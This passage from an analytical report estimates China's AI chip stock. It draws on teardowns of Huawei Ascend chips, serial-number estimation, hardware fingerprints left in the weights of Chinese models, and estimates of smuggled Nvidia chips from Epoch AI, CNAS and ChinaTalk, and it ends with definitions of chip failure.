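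Undeclared production at a known fab is probably the greater risk. The 52,000 wafers in the example are about 8% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026, and a known fab already has the tools, staff and deliveries to process them. Satellite images would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to compare the fab's wafer logs with its purchases of materials and its customers' declared chips, and also track the supply of memory chips.

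## Evidence from the chips themselves: teardowns, markings and serial numbers

Laboratories take finished chips apart, a process called a teardown, to find physical evidence of who made the parts. Serial numbers can sometimes show how many chips a company has made, and the numbers inside a published AI model can reveal what kind of chip computed them.

### What a teardown can establish

The outside of a chip's package usually carries a model name, a lot number and a date code. Many manufacturers use four digits for the year and week, so 2438 would mean the 38th week of 2024. The code normally gives the date of packaging, so a die stored for a year before packaging was made at least a year before the date shown.

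The laboratory X-rays the package to see how the parts fit together, then removes the casing and photographs the bare dies. Designers often etch a part number or a maker's mark into the silicon. Marks on the memory dies help identify the supplier and the memory generation. The photographs also show the size of the processor die, which analysts need to estimate how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of them will work.

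To find out which fab made the processor, the laboratory cuts through the die and examines it under an electron microscope. It measures the transistors, the wire spacing and the metal layers, and compares the results with measurements of chips of known origin. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that specializes in this work, identified TSMC's N7+ process in Huawei's original Ascend 910. Its analysis also covers the chip's wiring layers, memory cells and manufacturing cost.

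A single measurement, such as wire spacing, can make a chipmaker's technology look more advanced than it is. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) describes the first chip that SemiAnalysis examined in its new teardown laboratory, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC made it with its N+3 process, which spaces the finest wires 32.5 nanometers apart. That is closer than in Intel's 18A process, but SMIC's transistor density is 38% lower.

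### TechInsights' findings on the Ascend chips

Before the teardowns, people generally assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. Photographs showed its die was considerably larger than the original Ascend 910's. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was that SMIC's process packed transistors less densely than TSMC's.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's top AI products in October 2024 and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. It cited unnamed people who knew about the unpublished analysis. Huawei and TSMC both said they had not done business together since September 2020.

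*Surprise*, from the German technology site heise online, listed three possible explanations. Huawei could have stockpiled the dies before the 2020 cutoff, TSMC could still have been supplying it directly or through another company, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. Examining the silicon alone couldn't show which was correct, but evidence about the orders later pointed to an intermediary.

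TechInsights (2025) announced on August 25 that it had finished its first analyses of the newer 910C, and the findings became public in October. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. The high-bandwidth memory was an older type, which fits the stockpile that Chinese companies built up before the export controls of late 2024. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024. If so, the 910C was evidence of an old supply of dies, not of a new design made by TSMC for Huawei.

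These findings changed how analysts estimate Huawei's production. SMIC would have needed roughly 170,000 wafers, at 14 working dies per wafer, to make the dies for all the Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025. With dies from TSMC, Huawei needed none of that capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp, TSMC made the dies for the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. Analysts therefore began to estimate the size of Huawei's die stockpile and to ask how much memory Huawei had to go with it. TrendForce, citing a Washington think tank, put the stockpile at more than 2 million dies.

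SMIC's yield will matter more as the stockpile runs out. Repeated teardowns could show when that happens. If laboratories began to find SMIC dies in most new Ascends, analysts would have to return to counting SMIC's wafers.

### Why a teardown doesn't give a quantity

One output estimate in Notebookcheck is 653,000 910Cs with two TSMC dies each, or 1.3 million dies. A teardown can confirm that a 910C contains two TSMC dies. But because a chip looks the same inside however many were made, the 653,000 figure has to come from other evidence.

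Even the share of chips with TSMC dies is hard to establish from a few samples. If a share *s* of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, the chance of finding none in *n* random samples would be (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With five samples, that chance is still 5% when 45% of the chips have SMIC dies. Ruling out a SMIC share above 10% at the same 5% level would take about 30 samples, all without SMIC dies. Laboratories also buy whatever they can get, and five chips from one dealer may come from the same production batch, in which case they could be little more informative than one.

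### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Analysts can use serial numbers to estimate how many chips were made, which a teardown can't show. During the Second World War, the Allies used serial numbers from captured and destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. Statisticians call this type of estimation the German tank problem.

Suppose a factory numbers its products from 1 up to an unknown total, *N*. An analyst has a random sample of *k* products, and the highest number among them is *m*. Below *m* there are *m* − *k* numbers that the analyst hasn't seen. They fall into *k* gaps, one before the lowest number in the sample and one between each pair of neighbors, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*) ÷ *k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. In a random sample, the gap between *m* and *N* is, on average, the same size as the others. Adding it to *m* gives the estimate:

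N ≈ m + m/k − 1

For example, if four captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 unseen numbers. Adding the average gap, 14, to the highest number, 60, gives an estimate of 74 tanks.

The method worked remarkably well. Conventional intelligence put German production at around 1,400 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942. The serial numbers gave 246, and German records captured after the war gave 245. The figures for individual months were less exact:

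| Month | Tanks made, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high in the first of these months, then 10% and 4% too low. Conventional intelligence estimates were at least four and a half times the actual figure each time. Analysts relied mainly on gearbox numbers because these ran in two unbroken sequences, and used other parts as a check. In another case, they worked out how many wheel molds were in use from the wheels of two tanks. British wheel makers told them how many wheels that many molds could produce, which led to an estimate of 270 Panther tanks for February 1944, compared with 276 in the records.

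People have since applied the formula to electronics. It gave an estimate of 12.5 million Commodore 64 home computers, which agrees with the lower estimates from other sources.

### A worked example for AI chips

A hypothetical company numbers one model of AI chip from 1. Investigators read the numbers on 20 of these chips from different sellers, and the highest is 612,400. They estimate that the company made 612,400 + 612,400/20 − 1, or about 643,000 chips. If each chip counted as 0.8 H100e, like a 910C, the total would be about 514,000 H100e.

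The company must have made at least 612,400 chips. If it made *N*, the chance that all *k* numbers in a random sample are no higher than *m* is about (*m*/*N*)ᵏ. This chance falls to 5% when *N* is *m* × 20^(1/k), which gives an upper limit. The table shows how the result would change with sample size if the highest number stayed the same.

| Chips in the sample | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
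| 5 | 735,000 | 1.11 million |
| 20 | 643,000 | 711,000 |
| 100 | 619,000 | 631,000 |

Twenty serial numbers would therefore let us estimate Huawei's production far more precisely than anything now available. But this assumes that the numbers run in an unbroken sequence from a known start and that every chip is equally likely to be sampled.

The sample itself can reveal some mistakes. If the lowest of the 20 numbers were 231,900, the company probably didn't start at 1. A random sample from 643,000 chips would miss everything below that number less than once in 5,000 tries. When the start is unknown, the analyst can use the distance between the highest and lowest numbers instead:

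N ≈ (highest − lowest) × (k + 1) ÷ (k − 1) − 1

This gives about 421,000 chips, a third fewer than the original estimate.

A biased sample is harder to correct. Twenty chips from one smuggled shipment might have nearly consecutive serial numbers. If they all fell just below 100,000, the first formula would give about 105,000 no matter how many chips the company had made since. Older chips may also be easier to buy because their owners are replacing them, which would make the estimate too low.

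Modern serial numbers often violate the first assumption as well. A number may include codes for the factory, the product and the week of manufacture, with a counter that restarts every week. An analyst who worked out the code could estimate each week's production separately, but a sample of 20 chips spread over a year would include none from most weeks. A company could also skip numbers. If it used only every tenth one, the formula would give ten times the true total. If it drew numbers at random from a trillion possibilities, an analyst could use the highest to estimate roughly how large the range was, but not how many chips were made.

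Random serial numbers still allow an estimate by capture–recapture, as long as each chip's number is unique. An analyst records the numbers from one random sample of chips, later does the same for another, and counts the chips that appear in both. The total is about the size of the first sample times the size of the second, divided by the number of matches. For a stock of 2 million chips, two samples of 1,000 would probably produce one match or none. Two samples of 14,000 would produce about 100, enough for an error of around 10%. Only someone with wide access to data centers could collect that many numbers, and chips in a hidden warehouse would never enter either sample.

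### Labels and identities in the silicon

Most human-readable serial numbers are on a label or engraved on a circuit board or server. Anyone can peel off a label or print a copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a smuggling case in which US prosecutors allege that serial-number stickers ended up on replica servers.

An identity built into the silicon is much harder to move. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each recent data-center chip its own secret cryptographic key, stored in fuses on the die. To check the chip, a process called attestation, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the verifier uses Nvidia's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* uses the same procedure and software for Hopper and Blackwell chips.

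Each distinct key that produces a valid response to a verifier's challenge is good evidence of one distinct chip, so attestation can establish a minimum number of chips. It can't establish a maximum, because a chip without power won't respond and an owner can leave chips out. A valid response also doesn't show where a chip is, since a server in one country could forward the challenge to a chip in another and send back the response.

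Researchers have also tried to recognize chips by the small physical differences between them, which would not require a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a test on 24 rented H200s, with 20 runs of about 2.9 seconds each on every chip. Results from the same chip were generally closer to one another than to results from other chips, but occasionally results from the same chip differed a lot. A national inventory would be much harder, because 2 million chips form about 2 trillion pairs that a verifier might confuse, compared with 276 in this test.

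### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

All the methods so far require access to a chip. On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a method that needs only a finished AI model. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The United States requires a license to export those chips to China, and no one has reported one.

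The method relies on how training begins. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the developer's software sets them to random-looking values before training adjusts them. A formula produces these values from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same values.

The chip fills the weights in parallel using many threads, each producing its own series of values. According to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, a large enough job uses 2,048 threads per processor core. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 cores, so they use 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296.

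The number of threads determines where each value ends up. In a simplified version, the threads fill the first positions in order and then start again from thread 1. Position 300,000 gets the second value from thread 29,664 on an H100, but the first value from thread 300,000 on a B200. The two chips therefore produce different starting weights from the same seed.

Training changes most weights, but some stay close to their original values, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. The others keep a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) separately reports that models still carried a recognizable trace of their starting values after training on about 10 billion tokens. Leading models train on far more text, so this result alone doesn't show that the traces survive in them.

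Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and thread layouts for the one that best reproduced each model's traces. It then tested the result on weights it had left out of the search. With so many combinations, the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

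Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Unemployment Labs reproduced two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips.

| Model | Developer | Released (2026) | Cores | Blackwell chips for training (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | 148 | 1,000–1,500 |
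| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | 152 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | 148 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 152 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | 152 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | 152 | |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it, so it isn't clearly a separate case.

Unemployment Labs found only one other chip that could produce these patterns, AMD's MI300X, which also needs a license for China. An operator can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its cores. Nvidia's and AMD's chips perform one calculation slightly differently, which affected 377 of the values checked in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nvidia's version matched 363 and AMD's matched none. The test couldn't settle which company's chips produced the patterns in the other five models, but to produce them with AMD's,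 a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in this unusual way.

### What the traces show about possession

The traces identify the chip that created the starting weights, but a developer could have done most of the training on something else. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, mentions a Reuters report that DeepSeek made some use of Huawei's Ascend chips for V4. A model can also contain traces of more than one chip. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

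The estimates of how many chips each model needed assume that all the training ran on the same type of hardware. Unemployment Labs calculated the amount of computation from the size of the model and its training data, then divided it by how much a Blackwell chip could do in a few months at 35% of its peak speed. For the earlier DeepSeek-V3, this approach gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The full range for Kimi K3 is much wider, at 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

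The best estimates add up to 6,600–9,250 chips, or about 17,000–23,000 H100e, which is around 1% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The sum could count some chips twice, since DeepSeek may have trained both of its models on the same cluster. It also leaves out chips used for experiments or for serving customers. For both reasons, it isn't a reliable minimum or maximum for how many chips the developers have.

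An analyst can learn little from a model without Blackwell traces. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper, but the method can't distinguish the H800, which Nvidia once sold legally in China, from the restricted H100. A developer can also avoid leaving a trace by creating the starting weights on another chip. In February 2026, a US official said that DeepSeek would probably remove signs of American chips from its next model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The method also doesn't work for models whose developers keep the weights private.

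The main limitation for counting China's chips is that the traces don't show where a chip is. A B200 in Malaysia produces the same starting weights as one in China, so the traces can't show whether a developer possesses the chip or uses it remotely. Renting chips abroad is common. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asia.

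The US official whom Reuters quoted said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If both statements are correct, DeepSeek's chips count toward China's stock and Moonshot's toward Thailand's, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 carry the same 152-core trace.

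## Estimating smuggled and diverted chips

Neither the traces in Chinese AI models nor suppliers' sales records show how many restricted chips are in China. Analysts therefore add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found and estimate how much smuggling those cases leave out.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers chips that physically entered China through the end of 2025 and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, but it probably misses little earlier smuggling, because Gregory Allen, in written testimony to a US House committee, found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

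A smuggled chip has to leave its declared buyer and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI made one estimate from diversion cases outside China and another from the resale market inside China. Both are estimates of the same quantity, so in theory they should agree.

### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases. It excludes attempts that are known to have failed.

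| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Two cases make up about 90% of the capacity, so the total depends heavily on what happened in those two.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The only specific figure in the indictment for servers that reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers reached China in total.

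Grunewald identifies the reported buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and points out that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. That figure is reasonable, since 80,000 chips at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts each would need 118 megawatts. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so it's unlikely that OBON was running all the servers there, but this doesn't show where they went.

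The evidence for Megaspeed is weaker. Nvidia couldn't find Megaspeed's 50,000 chips in its 2025 audit, but later said it had substantially located them. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

### The detection rate

To get from the alleged cases to a total, Epoch AI reduces the list for doubtful allegations and then divides by the share of smuggling that someone has detected:

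Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI puts the accuracy of the reports at about 80%, with a 90% interval of 61–94%. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because nobody has a count of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, drawing on estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals.

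The study gives two ranges for this rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The simulation probably used 10–60%, because the note also gives a median of 24.5%. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model, and the median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of its two limits. That is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28% for 10–80%.

A simplified calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, then multiplies the total by 80%, which gives about 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling.

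| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.35 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 40% | 375,000 | 225,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. If Nvidia is right that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, the 600,000 in the table falls to about 430,000.

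Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable. At a 25% rate, the undetected smuggling would equal about five more schemes the size of Supermicro's, after the same reductions. Large schemes may be easier to find because they involve more money and people. If investigators had found all the large schemes and only a quarter of the small ones, the total would be about 220,000 H100e. But investigators may know of large cases they haven't made public. US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment appeared.

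### The resale market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors can advertise, which lets journalists find them. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11.

Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It generally assumes that a vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months after the April 2025 ban on the H20, it allows for rates of up to about 40,000 a year, because the Financial Times reported that one seller had sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. It estimates that 82% of smuggled chips (interval 57–96%) pass through vendors. The rest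 go directly to companies that arrange their own imports.

Suppose 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips in 2024, roughly the geometric midpoint of each range. That makes 120,000 chips, and dividing by 82% gives 146,000. But a few very large vendors can raise the average well above the typical figure. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips and the total, after the same division, is about 250,000. Journalists' interviews with a few dozen sellers can't establish the largest vendors' sales very precisely. Sellers may also exaggerate, and several may offer the same chips.

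Known deals provide a much lower minimum. Allen cites evidence from The Information that eight smuggling networks had each completed more than $100 million in H100 deals by mid-2024. At $50,000 per chip, the price in one reported order, those deals add up to at least 16,000 chips. The Financial Times later found that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in about three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year would total 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The Financial Times figure was a minimum, so the two are compatible, but only if the newspaper missed most of the market or sales were faster in other months.

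### Combining the two estimates

The resale simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation, for which the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blend's median is higher than a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000, which would be below 615,000 because the first figure gets more weight. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one very high draw pulls up the average even when the other draw is ordinary, which raises the median.

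Averaging also narrows the interval, because an error in one estimate can cancel an error in the other, but only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence, although these total fewer than 10,000 chips, and the Financial Times' $1 billion could also include many of the Supermicro servers. If Epoch AI had chosen one of the two estimates at random for each draw instead of averaging them, the bottom of the interval would have fallen from 290,000 to between 180,000 and 230,000, and the top would have been between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

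### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The median estimate is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated smuggling through small resellers and through larger cloud companies, using reported cases to set the inputs.

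CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. They would overstate the stock if several brokers listed the same chips, and would miss any chips that had already reached users.

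ChinaTalk adapted the CNAS method for 2025. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's conversions:

| Estimate | 2024 chips | 2024 H100e | 2025 chips | 2025 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes better chips. For 2024, it assumes 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, which has more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does. The difference in the number of chips is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

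ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100e for both years, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This total adds its own estimate of 312,000 H100e to the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips, counting each CNAS chip as one H100e. With the CNAS mix of chips, the total would be about 415,000 H100e.

Similar numbers in different units are easy to confuse. The "over 450,000" smuggled chips that Tavenner cites could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Either way, the figure probably repeats an existing estimate and adds no new evidence.

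The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, had already studied how many chips might be smuggled in *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023). ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI based its vendor model on the CNAS one, and thanks Grunewald, his CNAS co-author Tim Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria for feedback. All three estimates also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so one exaggerated report could raise them all.

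Smuggling estimates are also sensitive to individual cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, after the Supermicro charges. A new case doesn't necessarily justify such an increase. A 25% detection rate already accounts for large undiscovered schemes, and the new case may be one of them. If so, the detection rate should rise and the total should stay about the same.

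### Customs records and seizures

Customs records provide evidence that is independent of journalists' interviews. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024–25. In most of the cases for which Epoch AI lists a price, the price works out to about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. If the whole gap consisted of chips at those prices, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

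Part of the gap could come from legal trade. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are going next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong could therefore appear as a Malaysian product in China's records and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of the servers could also have contained H20s, which were legal to export to China until April 2025, or no AI chips at all. On the other hand, the gap would miss servers that smugglers declared as something else or sent by the many routes that don't involve Malaysia. The gap shows that smuggling of hundreds of thousands of H100e is plausible, but it doesn't set a minimum or maximum.

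Malaysia may soon be able to explain some of the gap. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will assist. Matching individual shipments in the two countries' records would show how much of the gap comes from classification.

Seizures are much weaker evidence of the total. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* describes the seizure of 72 servers in June 2026, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. The two shipments were worth about $25 million together, less than 2% of the average yearly gap in the customs records. Officials can also detect a scheme years later from invoices and testimony, so the detection rate could still be 25% even if the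 seizure rate is low.

Another rough check starts from ChinaTalk's separate estimate that Chinese AI companies need 2.8 million H100e of capacity. Subtracting legal imports, domestic production and rented capacity leaves about 400,000 H100e for smuggling, which is close to ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate and within Epoch AI's interval. But a 15% error in the 2.8 million would eliminate or double that remainder.

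### Evidence since April 2026

The nonprofit research group C4ADS looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain roughly 440 chips.

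The two sets of records together cover about 500 chips, or around 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. Kondi says this count almost certainly understates the true volume, because the records include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The documents are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but they don't support a reliable estimate of how many.

A much larger allegation concerns Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two people who know her, that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible, and the quantity is more than half of Epoch AI's total estimate for 2024 and 2025. But some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, and it is unclear how many are also part of the Megaspeed case.

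If the allegation is true and mostly separate from the earlier cases, it makes the low end of Epoch AI's interval unlikely. It would also mean that large schemes had gone undetected, contrary to the assumption behind the 220,000 H100e estimate above. Adding the new chips to the case list and still dividing by 25% would give well over a million H100e, but the detection rate would also have risen.

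Smaller cases continue to emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. Grunewald also mentions Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

No comparable estimate exists for 2026. If smugglers brought in as much capacity in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. Newer chips could raise that total, and prosecutions and tighter rules could lower it. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the United States began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil in November. WireScreen also found Chinese companies offering restricted chips to Russian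 buyers from warehouses in Hong Kong. Any chips that went on to Russia shouldn't count toward China's stock.

### State involvement

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. According to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the effort had run for at least two years under a working group led by the minister, Chen Yixin. The newspaper cited current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that Chen has repeatedly said that resisting Western technology restrictions is an important responsibility of the ministry. China has rejected the related espionage allegations as "pure fabrication".

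An earlier New York Times report found that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies tied to Alice Huang's family or business associates. Some of it paid for data centers that received Nvidia chips. The funding can't be converted into a number of chips because it also paid for other projects. The research didn't establish whether China's military had used the data centers.

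State support for smuggling makes a detection rate taken from tax evasion and corporate fraud less reliable. An intelligence agency can spend more on secrecy than a private smuggler, and people in China would take a greater risk by talking to journalists. Companies with official help may also need the open resale market less. If 50% of smuggled chips passed through vendors instead of 82%, Epoch AI's resale estimate would rise from 700,000 to about 1.15 million H100e.

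The diversion estimate would also rise. Suppose half of the 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling came from state-backed schemes with a 10% detection rate, and half from commercial schemes with a 25% rate. The total would be 1.05 million H100e. If state-backed schemes accounted for only a fifth of the detected smuggling, the total would be 780,000.

But a state-backed scheme isn't necessarily harder to detect. The chips still come from foreign suppliers and pass through foreign ports, where the ministry doesn't control the records. Foreign intelligence services watch the ministry closely, and their officials were among the newspaper's sources. The reported effort also overlaps with the period Epoch AI studied, so some of the known cases may already have had state help. No public report gives the number of chips the ministry helped bring in, so any adjustment to the median would be a guess.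 Still, the ministry's reported involvement is a good reason to take the upper part of Epoch AI's interval seriously.

### Nvidia's view

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The article reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 chips on China Telecom's network but could not tell where they physically were. That number is trivial, but it includes only the chips Lava found.

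As a share of Nvidia's business, smuggling is small even on Epoch AI's estimate. The 660,000 H100e are about 5% of the capacity that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2025. Compared with the 1.2 million H100e that China had acquired legally or made itself, they are a large addition:

| What the figure includes | Smuggled H100e | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $510 million of Supermicro servers | 29,000 | 2% |
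| Alleged cases after reductions, with nothing undetected | 150,000 | 11% |
| Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 290,000 | 19% |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 35% |
| Top of Epoch AI's interval | 1.6 million | 57% |

Smuggling would be a negligible part of China's stock only if most of the allegations were false and investigators had missed almost nothing. Even the 29,000 H100e in the first row could train about four models like Kimi K3 at once, based on Unemployment Labs' best estimates of the chips that model needed. ChinaTalk fairly questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, since Nvidia wouldn't service them. That affects what China can do with the chips but not how many it has.

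Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing capacity available to China. The rented chips are generally legal, so this is not an estimate of smuggling alone.

Nvidia's own records could narrow the range. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 national security and AI policy specialists have asked the US Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia kept supplying customers after receiving evidence of diversion. Nvidia's board announced its own committee the same day. An investigation with access to orders, customer correspondence and service requests could find schemes that never reached the press, and would give analysts a better basis for estimating the detection rate than tax evasion does.

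## Subtracting failed and retired chips

The last term in the chip balance is permanent losses. Published failure rates run from under 1% a year to 5% a month, mostly because people use the word "failure" for different events:

- Job interruption: a training run stops. One faulty chip can halt thousands of working ones, and a software bug can halt them when every chip is sound.
- Repairable fault: a chip stops working until someone resets it, reconnects it or replaces a part.
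- Permanent failure: the chip no longer works and nobody can repair it at a reasonable cost.
- Retirement: the owner switches off a working chip, usually because a newer one does the same work with less electricity.

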